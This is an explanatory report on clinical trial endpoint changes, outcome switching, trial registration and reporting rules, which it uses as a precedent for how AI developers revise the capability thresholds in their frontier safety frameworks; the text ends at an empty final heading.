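# Clinical trial outcome switching and protocol amendment rules as a precedent for changing AI capability thresholds

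## What a trial endpoint is and what a capability threshold is

A clinical trial is an experiment on volunteers that compares one treatment with another, or with a placebo. Before it starts, the researchers write down the outcome they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, which is called the primary endpoint. Outcome switching is reporting a different outcome from the one written down, without telling readers. Medicine has responded with public trial registers, rules on what published reports must contain, audits, and formal approval of changes to trial plans.

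Companies that build the most advanced AI systems also set out in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as helping someone with modest technical training make a biological weapon, and what safeguards a system with each ability would need. The published description of such an ability is usually called a capability threshold. Developers revise their thresholds, much as trial sponsors revise their endpoints, and medical researchers have had far longer to learn what can go wrong with such changes.

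### One trial from protocol to publication

Suppose a company wants permission to sell a new tablet for adults with severe asthma. The company is the sponsor of the tablet's trial. The European Medicines Agency's text of the international standard for running trials, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), defines a sponsor as whoever takes responsibility for starting a trial, managing it and arranging the funding.

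The sponsor first writes a protocol, the document that sets out the trial's objectives, design, methods and statistics. In this invented case, the trial will randomly assign 1,200 patients at forty hospitals to take either the new tablet or a placebo for 52 weeks.

The protocol also has to name the endpoints, or outcomes, which are the results the trial measures to compare the two groups. An endpoint can be an event such as a stroke, a symptom such as pain or a bodily function such as the ability to walk, according to *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can also be a surrogate, a stand-in measure that doctors expect to predict a real benefit. The asthma company's primary endpoint is the number of severe attacks per patient over the 52 weeks, and it defines a severe attack as one that needs at least three days of steroid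 tablets or a night in hospital. Lung function, a symptom score and days off work are secondary endpoints, which can support the main finding or show further effects.

The FDA says in a podcast on the guidance that a drug that fails to show an effect on its primary endpoints "won't get approved". The biostatistician Evans (2007) describes such a case in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*. The Physicians' Health Study found signs that aspirin prevented heart attacks, but its primary endpoint was death from any cause, where a benefit looked unlikely. The FDA declined to approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because the trial had not named them as its primary endpoint.

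The next document, the statistical analysis plan, is more technical. It sets out how the statisticians will draw conclusions from the data, including how they will handle a patient who stops taking the tablets in week ten. Writing all this down before anyone can know the results is called prespecification. The company then enters the plan in a trial registry, a public database that records the date of the entry and keeps later versions, so that anyone can compare the published paper with the original plan.

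In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who treat and assess them know who is taking which treatment, and nor do the drug company's staff who deal with them. For example, the tablets may reach hospitals already packed, with labels that show only a patient number and a treatment period. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) says blinding is meant to limit conscious and unconscious bias, for instance in how doctors care for patients or judge their progress. Blinding also protects the choice of endpoint, because someone who cannot see which group is doing better cannot pick the measure on which the drug looks best.

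The protocol schedules an interim analysis, an examination of the results so far, for halfway through the trial and states in advance what finding would justify stopping. The company assigns this analysis to a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews safety and effectiveness at intervals and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. In this example, the committee recommends continuing and does not share the interim results.

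When the last patient has finished, the staff check the data, lock them so that nobody can alter them, and only then find out which treatment each patient received. The statisticians run the planned analysis. The company sends a full report to the regulators and a shorter paper to a journal. If all has gone well, the primary endpoint and its definition are the same in the protocol, the registry entry and the paper.

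### Amendment, switch and vague endpoint

Trials often go less smoothly, and three different things can then happen to an endpoint. People confuse them easily.

Suppose that in the eighth month another research group publishes evidence that doctors in different countries prescribe steroid tablets so differently that courses of tablets are a poor measure of how ill a patient was. The asthma company, still blinded, decides to count only attacks that put a patient in hospital. It issues a protocol amendment, which is a documented change to the protocol with its own number and date. Evans recommends that the sponsor also update the registry entry and the statistical analysis plan, and that the eventual paper describe the change, the reasons for it, who made the decision and whether they had seen unblinded data. He argues that changing the endpoint may even be ethically necessary if new knowledge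 has made the original question uninformative.

A change can be declared openly and still be unsound, though. If the company had issued the same amendment a week after breaking the blind, everyone could have read it, but the FDA would still have objected. The agency considers redefining the primary endpoint after unblinding "almost always" unacceptable, because nobody can readily assess the bias this introduces. Whether the people who made a change could have known the results is a separate question from whether they disclosed it. For Evans, the main test is whether the decision was independent of the trial's own data.

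In an undeclared switch, the company breaks the blind and finds, for example, that the two groups had about the same number of severe attacks, but that patients on the drug took fewer days off work. Without amending the protocol, it writes a paper that presents days off work as the main result and puts severe attacks in a supplementary table or leaves them out. The registry still lists the original endpoint, so only readers who check it will find the mismatch. A switch can also involve dropping an endpoint or adding one that was never in the protocol. In 2007, Evans already described changed endpoints as frequent.

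Outsiders can struggle to tell a switched endpoint from a documented change. A large trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone reported that patients on the drug went longer without dying or having a heart attack or stroke. Critics objected that an earlier article listing the trial's endpoints had not included this combination. In Evans's account, the trialists replied that their executive committee had noticed the omission after the trial began and had added the combined endpoint to a revised analysis plan before anyone unblinded the data. If so, the change was properly documented, but the published list was out of date, and critics relying on it naturally concluded that the trialists had switched endpoints.

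In the remaining case, nothing changes. Suppose the protocol had said only "asthma attacks". The FDA points out that a trial can measure a recurring event by whether it happened during the period, how long it took to first happen, or how often it happened. An attack could also mean one that needed steroids or one that needed hospital admission. Together, these choices give at least six versions of the endpoint, all consistent with the protocol. After unblinding, the statisticians can compute all six and the company can publish the one that makes the drug look best.

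Real protocols leave this kind of room for interpretation. Evans gives the example of a drug trial whose endpoint is "CD4 count", a count of certain immune cells, over 24 weeks of treatment. This could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells. Even "mortality" is too loose for the FDA, since researchers might compare the share of patients alive on a fixed date or the whole pattern of survival times. Evans classes choosing late among such readings as cherry-picking, just like switching endpoints after seeing the data, because it raises the false positive rate, the chance that a treatment with no effect appears to work. It is also the hardest of these practices to catch, because a vague protocol still agrees with the published paper, whereas an amendment leaves a dated record and a switch leaves a discrepancy between the two documents.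 The only protection is to fix the exact definition and the method of analysis beforehand.

### Capability thresholds and frontier safety frameworks

AI developers test their most advanced models, often called frontier models, for abilities that could lead to severe harm. The results have to be judged against some limit, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that, if a model has it, requires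 additional safety measures before the developer goes ahead.

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the most principled of these and computation as a very imperfect proxy for danger. But they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions.

A frontier safety framework is a published document that sets out a developer's capability thresholds and its response to each. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds, though not necessarily ones based on capabilities.

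A model crosses one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include automated filters on dangerous exchanges, exemptions from those filters for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. This is version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed by Anthropic as current on 2 December.

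Someone then has to decide whether a given model meets the description. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers commonly do this in three ways. They can compare the model's scores on biology tests with those of an earlier model that they judged safe. They can test for a particular skill that experts believe amateurs need but lack, such as practical laboratory work. Or they can have novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. This last design is close to a clinical trial, with two groups and an endpoint.

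The threshold is much less precise than the endpoint of a well-planned trial. "Significantly help" has no number to define it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In the asthma trial example, this wording is closer to "asthma attacks" than to a count of nights in hospital.

### Who writes the test

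Trial endpoints and capability thresholds involve a similar conflict of interest, because the party that benefits from the result writes the test and can change it. A drug company chooses the endpoint, organises the trial and earns money if the drug succeeds. An AI developer describes the dangerous ability, runs or commissions the tests, and faces extra cost and perhaps delay if its model has that ability. The drug company hopes its drug will meet the endpoint, while the developer has reason to hope its model stays below the threshold.

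Anthropic is open about this power. It calls its policy voluntary and "a living document", and has issued nine versions since September 2023. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the changes, so its revisions are more like declared amendments than silent switches.

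A revision does not imply bad faith. Anthropic says it updates its policy because it keeps learning about AI capabilities and risks, and Evans defends some endpoint changes for much the same reason. A revision can loosen a threshold, so that safeguards are required later or less often, or tighten it, with the opposite effect. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a revision follows from better knowledge or from an inconvenient result.

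Drug companies face that difficulty under supervision. Regulators, ethics committees and journal editors can ask to see the original plan, and some of them can refuse a change or disregard a result that depends on one. Little published work fully examines which of medicine's tools for supervising such changes would suit AI capability thresholds, so most of the answer has to be argued by comparing the medical rules, and the evidence about how well they work, with what AI developers have written and done.

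## Why changing an endpoint can mislead, and when it does not

Two groups of patients will differ a little on almost any measure even if the drug does nothing, because some people have a better year than others. Statisticians therefore calculate the p-value, which is how often luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the trial. By convention, a drug succeeds on an endpoint if the p-value is below 5%, so a useless drug will succeed on a single endpoint about one time in twenty. Medical researchers accept that risk, but it stays that low only if they give the drug one chance to succeed.

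### More endpoints, more false positives

Suppose the asthma tablet has no effect, and the company tests two independent endpoints, each with a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that both do is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one false success is nearly 10%. With k independent endpoints, that chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>.

| Independent endpoints (k) | False positive in either direction, 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup> | False positive in the drug's favour, 1 − 0.975<sup>k</sup> |
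|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |

The middle column includes false signs of harm, which a company looking for a better endpoint would ignore. The FDA therefore counts only errors in the drug's favour, which gives the lower figures in the right column. By either count, a company that can choose freely among ten independent endpoints has a false positive rate eight or nine times its apparent rate.

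Real endpoints are rarely independent. Patients who have fewer severe attacks also tend to spend fewer nights in hospital, so a chance selection of patients that improves one result usually improves the other. The second test therefore raises the false-positive rate by less than an independent test would. If two endpoints always moved together, testing both would be the same as testing one, and the rate would stay at 5%. With partial correlation, the rate is between 5% and the figure in the table.

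The same arithmetic applies to a vague endpoint, because the chance of a false positive depends on how many analyses the researchers could have chosen from. If the four interpretations of "CD4 count" in Evans's example were independent, a useless drug would have nearly a 10% chance of looking good on at least one. All four use the same blood tests, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 2.5%. The FDA similarly warns about analysing one outcome at several doses, at several time points or in several subgroups.

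Statisticians can correct for multiple endpoints if they know how many there were. The simplest correction divides the 5% among them, so each of five endpoints must pass at 1%. A trial that must succeed on every endpoint needs no correction, because it can succeed in only one way, but it is more likely to miss a real effect. In the FDA's example, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a benefit on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Missing a real effect is the more worrying error for AI thresholds, where a developer usually hopes to find nothing. After an undeclared switch, readers cannot correct for multiple endpoints, because they see one endpoint and one p-value and don't know how many other endpoints the company tried.

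### When the choice does not depend on the data

Changing an endpoint does not by itself raise the false positive rate. If the asthma company chose its new endpoint at random, a tablet with no effect would still have a 5% chance of passing. The rate rises when the results influence the choice, which is why Evans requires the decision to be independent of the trial's own data. To check this, he asks where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim data, and who is making the decision.

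A change to an endpoint is more credible if information from outside the trial prompted it. ACTIV-5, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, began with a scale of patients' condition on day 8 as its primary endpoint. After other research produced new evidence about one of the drugs, the trialists changed the primary endpoint for that drug to death or the need for a ventilator. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials*, a review that describes the change, adds that the staff who make such a change, and any statisticians who do calculations for it, must be blinded to the difference between the groups.

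Interim data can influence a decision even if nobody has formally analysed them. Evans gives the example of a doctor who notices changes in certain patients and attributes them to the new drug. That doctor already has some sense of the result, especially in an unblinded trial.

Evans gives most weight to who makes the decision to change an endpoint. Whoever decides should not know any of the results, which may rule out the sponsor, the investigators and even the data monitoring committee, because it reviews interim results. He suggests an outside advisory committee that has seen none of the trial's data. He also cites the statistician Wittes, who would consider a new primary endpoint if "airtight procedures" separate the people making the change from any data that could hint at the treatment's effect.

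The Post-CABG trial met this condition in an unusual way. It compared aggressive with moderate cholesterol lowering in 1,351 patients who had had heart bypass surgery, and its investigators deliberately started without a primary endpoint. They took X-ray images of the patients' grafted vessels at entry and did not repeat them until an average of 4.3 years later. No endpoint data could exist in the meantime, so they used the wait to define the endpoint and work out the analysis. *The effect of aggressive lowering of low density lipoprotein* (1997), the trial's report, gives the endpoint as the average percentage of each patient's grafts that had narrowed by at least 0.6 mm. Evans does not generally recommend starting without an endpoint, but he accepts that this one was chosen independently of the data.

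PROactive, the pioglitazone trial whose published list of endpoints was out of date, is harder to judge. *Secondary prevention of macrovascular events in patients with type 2 diabetes* (Dormandy, Charbonnel and colleagues, 2005) reported results for 5,238 patients. The primary endpoint combined death, heart attack, stroke and acute coronary syndrome with amputations and procedures to restore blood flow in the heart or legs. At least one of these happened to 514 patients on the drug and 572 on placebo, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.095). The paper instead based its conclusion on death, heart attack or stroke, which it called the main secondary endpoint. The figures for that endpoint were 301 and 358 (p = 0.027).

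In a *Lancet* commentary, *The PROactive study*, Yki-Jarvinen (2005) thought it unfortunate that the primary endpoint had included procedures, because they are a less specific measure than disease and tend to hide a drug's effect. Yudkin and Freemantle objected in a letter that this argument was post hoc. They had found in their own review of combined endpoints that including procedures generally made a significant result more likely. They considered the secondary result exploratory. Dormandy replied that the trialists had submitted the added endpoint to the FDA before unblinding.

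If Dormandy's account is right, PROactive does fairly well on Evans's questions, because only the data monitoring committee saw unblinded results. But the change did not come from outside evidence, and the executive committee that made it included two representatives of the sponsors. The larger weakness is that PROactive had not shown an effect on its primary endpoint. Adding an endpoint while blinded makes it a legitimate secondary endpoint but not a primary one, and the FDA's position is that positive secondary results can be interpreted once a trial has shown an effect on its primary endpoint.

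Even an independent change can harm a trial. Evans points out that doctors and patients who hear of a new primary endpoint may conclude the drug is failing, and some may then leave the trial or decline to join it.

### What blinded data can give away

Independence is not guaranteed even when the people considering a change see only pooled data, in which both groups are mixed together. Evans warns that pooled figures can still suggest the treatment's effect. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and 95% of all patients respond. Even if everyone in one group responded, 90% of the other group must have too, so the drug cannot be ahead by more than ten percentage points. A sponsor who realises this has a reason to look for another endpoint.

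In CAPRICORN, a trial of the heart drug carvedilol, the data monitoring committee noted that fewer patients overall were dying than expected and that the trial could not be completed as planned. The steering committee then added a second primary endpoint, death or hospital admission for heart disease. According to *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, a review of trial reports, the steering committee split the 5% significance level between the two, giving 4.5% to the new endpoint and 0.5% to the original one, death from any cause. The split accounts for the extra chance of success from having two endpoints, but it does not settle whether the low death rate had given the decision makers a hint about the drug.

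Posch and Proschan (2012), in *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, used a permutation test to work out when a change based on pooled data is safe. At the end of the trial, the statisticians keep every patient's outcome as it is, shuffle the labels "drug" and "placebo" in all the ways the randomisation could have produced, and count how often a shuffled trial shows a difference as large as the real one. If the treatment affected nothing that the decision makers looked at, they could not have learned from the pooled data who was in which group. They would have chosen the same endpoint under any shuffle, so the false positive rate stays at its intended level.

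Posch and Proschan illustrate this with a trial of diets and blood pressure. Suppose its endpoint had been a rise of at least 10 mmHg, and the pooled data showed too few such rises for any difference to reach significance. The investigators could lower the threshold to 5 mmHg while still blinded, and the permutation test would remain valid.

The weak point is the condition that the treatment affected nothing the investigators looked at. Posch and Proschan imagine an unscrupulous investigator who asks for blinded data on deaths, serious AIDS-related illness and the amount of the experimental drug in each patient's blood. The blood levels show who is taking the drug, so the investigator can work out which of the other two outcomes looks better and choose it as the endpoint. Even without individual records, the investigator could tell which outcome the drug appeared to affect more by knowing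 how strongly the blood level correlated with each.

The permutation test remains formally valid even in this case, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A significant result shows only that the treatment affected at least one of the things the investigator examined, which may just be the level of the drug in the blood. This limit applies even when the investigator is honest. The one exception is that if the decision makers looked at only two candidate endpoints, with no missing data, choosing between them cannot push the false positive rate above its limit.

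Ordinary medical measurements can reveal which group a patient is in almost as well as a drug level can. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* (Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr, 2015) considers fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug that lowers the number of certain white blood cells. It uses average counts of 1.8 billion cells per litre on placebo and 0.55 billion on the higher dose, with a standard deviation of 0.31 billion. With these figures, a cut-off halfway between the averages would put about 98% of patients in the right group.

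Żebrowska and colleagues studied changes to the number of patients, not the endpoint, but the leak works the same way. In their worst case, a sponsor who used blinded data on a second endpoint to decide how many more patients to recruit could raise the false positive rate from 2.5% to 6.2%, as high as if there had been no blinding. For a trial modelled on a real fingolimod study, the maximum was between 5.4% and 5.9%, or about 3.5% with limits on how far the sponsor could change the number of patients. These are upper bounds for a sponsor who exploits every clue, which Żebrowska and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. Their results support established methods of adjusting a trial's size from blinded data, provided that the sponsor fixes the exact rule beforehand and has to follow it, but a general permission to make blinded adjustments does not offer the same protection.

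### Changing the endpoint between interim analyses

Even perfect independence leaves a statistical problem if a trial has interim analyses. In a group-sequential trial, statisticians test the results at several planned points, and the trial stops early if the drug is clearly working. Each test adds another chance of a false positive, so they divide the total allowed chance, commonly 2.5% in the drug's favour, across the tests and require stronger evidence at each than a single test would need. That calculation assumes that every test uses the same endpoint.

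*Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) works out how to change an endpoint without misleading when the reason for the change comes from outside the trial. It starts from ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in 1,062 patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The original endpoint was the patient's condition on day 15. In April 2020, outside data suggested that the illness could last longer than expected, and the trial changed its endpoint to time to recovery, measured over 29 days.

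Their method assumes that the trial's own results did not prompt the change, that the old endpoint no longer matters as a primary one, and that the trial was already recording the new endpoint for every patient. If the trial was not recording it, they see no alternative to running what is essentially a new trial.

Testing the new endpoint in the ordinary way can then go wrong in two ways. If the trial continues, the statisticians may test the new endpoint at several looks without correcting for the repeated testing. If the trial has already stopped because the old endpoint looked good, the stopping point depended partly on luck. A run of patients who happened to do well may have produced the good result, and if the two endpoints are correlated, the same patients will make the new one look better than it should.

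Yarahmadi and colleagues measured both effects by simulating trials with up to five looks. When the endpoint changed at the second look, ordinary tests gave false positives between 5.2% and 6.0% of the time, more than double the intended 2.5%. When it changed at the last look or after the trial had stopped, the rate was between 2.6% and 4.2%, and the excess came from the correlation. The cautious alternative, treating the new endpoint as if it had been the trial's endpoint from the start, was too strict. In one scenario it had a 65% chance of detecting a real benefit, compared with 76% for their own method.

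Their correction recalculates how strong the evidence on the new endpoint must be at each look. It accounts for the looks that used the old endpoint and for the correlation between the two endpoints, which the statisticians can estimate from the trial. Nobody knows the drug's true effect on the old endpoint, so they set the required strength by assuming the effect that would produce the most false positives. In the simulations, the false positive rate with the correction stayed between 1.2% and 2.7%.

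The timing of an endpoint change can alter the verdict on the same data. In a simulated COVID-19 trial, the new endpoint gave a test statistic of 2.24 at the third look, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the trial had used the old endpoint until then and changed only after stopping, the corrected threshold would have been 2.09, and the drug would have passed. If the change had come after the first look, the threshold would have been 2.37, and the trial would have had to continue to the fourth look, where the drug passed. The threshold is higher for the earlier change because the new endpoint would have been used to decide when to stop, which creates more chances to pass by luck.

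This kind of calculation cannot show that a change came from outside the trial. If the trial's own results on the old endpoint influenced the change, Yarahmadi and colleagues point to a different method that takes those results into account and requires stronger evidence. Their own correction also does not fix the estimate of how well the drug works, which is likely to be biased.

### Choosing on early patients and testing on later ones

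Evans describes one way to choose an endpoint using a trial's own data. In a very large and long trial, the investigators can look for promising endpoints in a first stage, then test the one they choose using only data collected after that stage has ended. If the asthma company examined ten endpoints in its first 400 patients and picked the best, luck might well explain the choice. But that luck would not carry over to the next 800 patients, so a useless tablet would have the usual 5% chance of passing the test in those patients.

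The final test does not use data from the first 400 patients, so the company needs a larger trial or must accept a greater risk of missing a real effect. It also has to fix the dividing line before the later data exist, or it could choose the line as well as the endpoint. A sponsor can write both stages into the protocol from the start. That would fit the draft international guideline on adaptive trials, which covers "prospectively planned modifications" based on accumulating data (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*).

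## Registration and reporting rules that make a change visible

Readers can judge a changed endpoint only if they know that it changed. A doctor who has only the published paper cannot answer Evans's questions about who made the decision and what they had seen. Journal editors and legislators responded by requiring researchers to publish their plans early and explain any departures from them. These rules allow any change and leave readers to decide whether it was sound.

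### The journal editors' condition for publication

Until 2005, researchers could mostly choose whether to register a trial, and a company could keep quiet about one that went badly. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable results from trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. *Journal editors issue new requirements*, a news report from the time, describes bills in both houses of Congress and an American Medical Association recommendation that registration be compulsory for all trials. The drug industry's trade group announced its own online database of members' results.

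That September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* (2004) that its eleven member journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would not consider a trial for publication unless the researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time they began enrolling patients. The journals could impose this sanction without a law. The rule covered trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of registered trials then rose substantially.

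Each entry had to include the hypothesis, the treatments, the target number of patients, the funder, the key dates, and definitions of the primary and secondary outcomes. The registry had to be searchable, free to read and open to anyone with a trial to register. A non-profit organisation had to run it and have a way to check that entries were valid. The editors knew of only one registry that qualified, the US National Library of Medicine's ClinicalTrials.gov.

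The editors were arguing against hidden trials. Doctors usually change their practice because of many studies taken together, so a missing trial distorts the evidence they rely on. But a dated entry that defines the outcomes also lets readers compare them with those in the paper, which can reveal switched endpoints. The editors expected sponsors to object that competitors would see their plans. They replied that greater public confidence would make up for this disadvantage, and that volunteers deserve to know that their contribution will inform medical decisions.

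The ICMJE reviewed its policy in 2007 in *Clinical trial registration: looking back and moving ahead*, and adopted the World Health Organization's definition of a trial for studies that began enrolling from July 2008. It also promised not to treat a short summary of results in the registry as prior publication, so researchers could post one without losing the chance to publish in a journal. Its current policy, *L. Clinical Trials*, requires researchers to register a trial by the time the first patient consents to enrol, and counts an entry from the day they first submitted it. If the registry posts the entry much later, editors may ask why.

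### The US law and its unused fines

In 2007, Congress made registration a legal duty for many trials. The law firm King & Spalding (2026), in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, traces the duty to section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act and to a federal rule that sets out the details and took effect in January 2017. The law and the rule cover trials of FDA-regulated products with a US connection, but not phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, or feasibility studies of devices.

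A sponsor must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, a looser deadline than the journals set. It must normally post results within a year of taking the last measurement for the primary outcome. The results must include primary outcomes, secondary outcomes and adverse events, according to another law firm's guide, McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. If that last measurement came after the 2017 rule took effect, the sponsor must also post the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, with their amendments.

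The FDA enforces these duties in stages. It first sends a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor a chance to correct the problem voluntarily. If it then confirms a violation, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that does not correct the violation within 30 days risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day (Clinical Leader, 2026).

The FDA has rarely gone beyond the first stage, the pre-notice. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, by the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), reports that as of April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July, the FDA's table of notices on *ClinicalTrials.gov* still listed no penalties. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. If both are formal notices, the total number of formal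 notices is ten. The FDA had earlier sent Duchesnay a pre-notice about missing results from a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents.

Many more trials appear to be overdue. On 30 March 2026, the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had posted no results. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026) cites a lower figure of 21.5% from an independent tracker. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the discrepancy on a badly written law, because the FDA has to study each trial's files to determine whether the law applies.

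People disagree about why trial results go missing and what to do about it. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. TranspariMED's founder expects the reminders to bring out hundreds of missing results, as similar ones have in Europe, while the law professor Christopher Morten worries that they may be "more symbolic than substantive". Campaigners had already petitioned for tougher enforcement. In response, the FDA (2024) said it took its enforcement role seriously. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines.

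Even strict enforcement would do little about outcome switching. The FDA can issue a notice if a sponsor fails to register a trial, fails to submit required information or knowingly submits something false or misleading. A sponsor that openly edits the primary outcome in its registry entry, and then posts its results on time, has done none of these. The law mainly helps by creating a record in which others can find the edit.

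### Tracing a change through the registry

When a sponsor updates an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry keeps the earlier version with its date, and anyone can open it. If the company running the invented asthma trial enrolled its first patient on 20 March 2024 and the last patient's final visit was on 10 April 2026, the entry's history might look like this.

| Version | Date | Primary outcome |
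|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March 2024 | Severe attacks per patient over 52 weeks |
| 2 | 12 November 2024 | Attacks needing a hospital stay, per patient over 52 weeks |
| 3 | 9 June 2026 | Days off work over 52 weeks |

The company then publishes a paper with days off work as the main result. A reader who checks only the current registry entry will find that it matches the paper. The entry's history shows that the company planned to count severe attacks, narrowed the definition while the trial was running, and replaced the endpoint two months after the last visit, when it could have known the results. The narrower definition may well be sound, but the company needs a very good explanation for replacing the endpoint so late.

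Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of check into a procedure in *COMPare*. They looked first for a published protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one whose change log let them work out the original outcomes. If they found neither, they used the last version in the registry's archive from before the trial began, which in the asthma trial would be version 1. They then searched the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome, and for new outcomes that were not labelled as new. Each trial took them between one and seven hours, more than most doctors can spend on a paper.

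Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a classification with five types of mismatch. A paper may demote the registered primary outcome to a secondary one, omit it, introduce a new primary outcome, promote a secondary one, or measure the same outcome at a different time. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues also describe subtler changes, such as using a different questionnaire or counting the patients who improved instead of averaging the improvement. These changes can leave the outcome's name intact, so a reader who compares only the names can miss them.

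The dates in the archive show when the sponsor updated the registry, not when it made the decision. PROactive's critics ran into a similar problem with an outdated list of endpoints. The archive also doesn't show who had seen unblinded data. Its advantage is that a government library keeps the old versions, so the sponsor writes them but does not control the archive. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps the log of changes to its own safety policy.

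### What authors have to disclose

Readers have to find a change in the registry for themselves, whereas under reporting guidelines the researchers should point it out. The best known of these guidelines is CONSORT, a checklist of what the published report of a randomised trial should contain. It first appeared in 1996, and its 2010 version included fully defined primary and secondary outcomes and "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons".

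Item 10 of CONSORT 2025 replaces that sentence. It says authors should report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses that were "not prespecified". Including analyses matters because a company can keep its endpoint and still change the result by analysing it differently. If the asthma company had planned to compare the number of attacks per patient but reported the time to the first attack, it might have argued under the 2010 wording that the outcome was still asthma attacks. Under item 10 it would have to declare the unplanned analysis.

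The new wording is looser in one respect, because it lets authors judge which changes to an outcome are important, whereas they previously had to report any change. Hopewell and colleagues limit this discretion in their explanation of the item. They call for authors to report all major changes, and they include outcomes and methods of analysis among the things that might change. A separate item still requires the report to list all prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, so an author who follows the whole checklist cannot drop one without disclosing it.

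Hopewell and colleagues illustrate item 10 with two disclosures from real trials. One describes a change like that in CAPRICORN, where a low overall death rate led the steering committee to add a second primary endpoint. In it, the trialists name the old and new endpoints and explain that the data monitoring committee had noticed the problem during a blinded analysis. They also say that the added endpoint was already the first secondary endpoint in their plan, so they had not devised it in response to the problem.

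Two sentences are enough to disclose what changed, who decided, what prompted the decision and that the analysis behind it was blinded. They omit the date, although Hopewell and colleagues want authors to report when changes were made. Readers also can't tell from them whether the pooled death rate had given some indication of the drug's effect, so an honest and fairly complete disclosure can still leave the main statistical question unanswered.

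The other disclosure is easier to check, because the reason for the change came from outside the trials and readers can compare the old and new numbers. Researchers running eczema trials had planned to detect a difference of 3 points on a symptom score, a figure based on patients with moderate or severe eczema in specialist care. New evidence suggested that even a change of 2.1 to 2.9 points was likely to exceed measurement error. The researchers amended the protocol to look for a difference of 2.5 points and raised the target for each trial from 200 patients to 303.

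These disclosures depend on a clear original plan, which is the subject of a companion checklist for protocols called SPIRIT. The groups behind the two checklists updated them together and aligned their wording. SPIRIT 2025 accordingly asks for the same four details of each outcome as CONSORT 2025:

- the variable, such as systolic blood pressure
- the form in which the analysis uses it, such as the change since the start
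- the way of summarising it for a group, such as an average or a proportion
- the time of measurement

A protocol that gave all four would rule out the different readings of "CD4 count" that Evans describes. Under SPIRIT 2025, a protocol should also include a version date and identifier, and a plan for telling the people concerned about important amendments. Hopewell and colleagues add that every new version of the protocol or the statistical analysis plan should record what changed, when and why. They want the trial's steering committee to approve the protocol before the first patient joins, and the analysis plan before the dataset closes.

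### Late entries, vague entries and unchecked reasons

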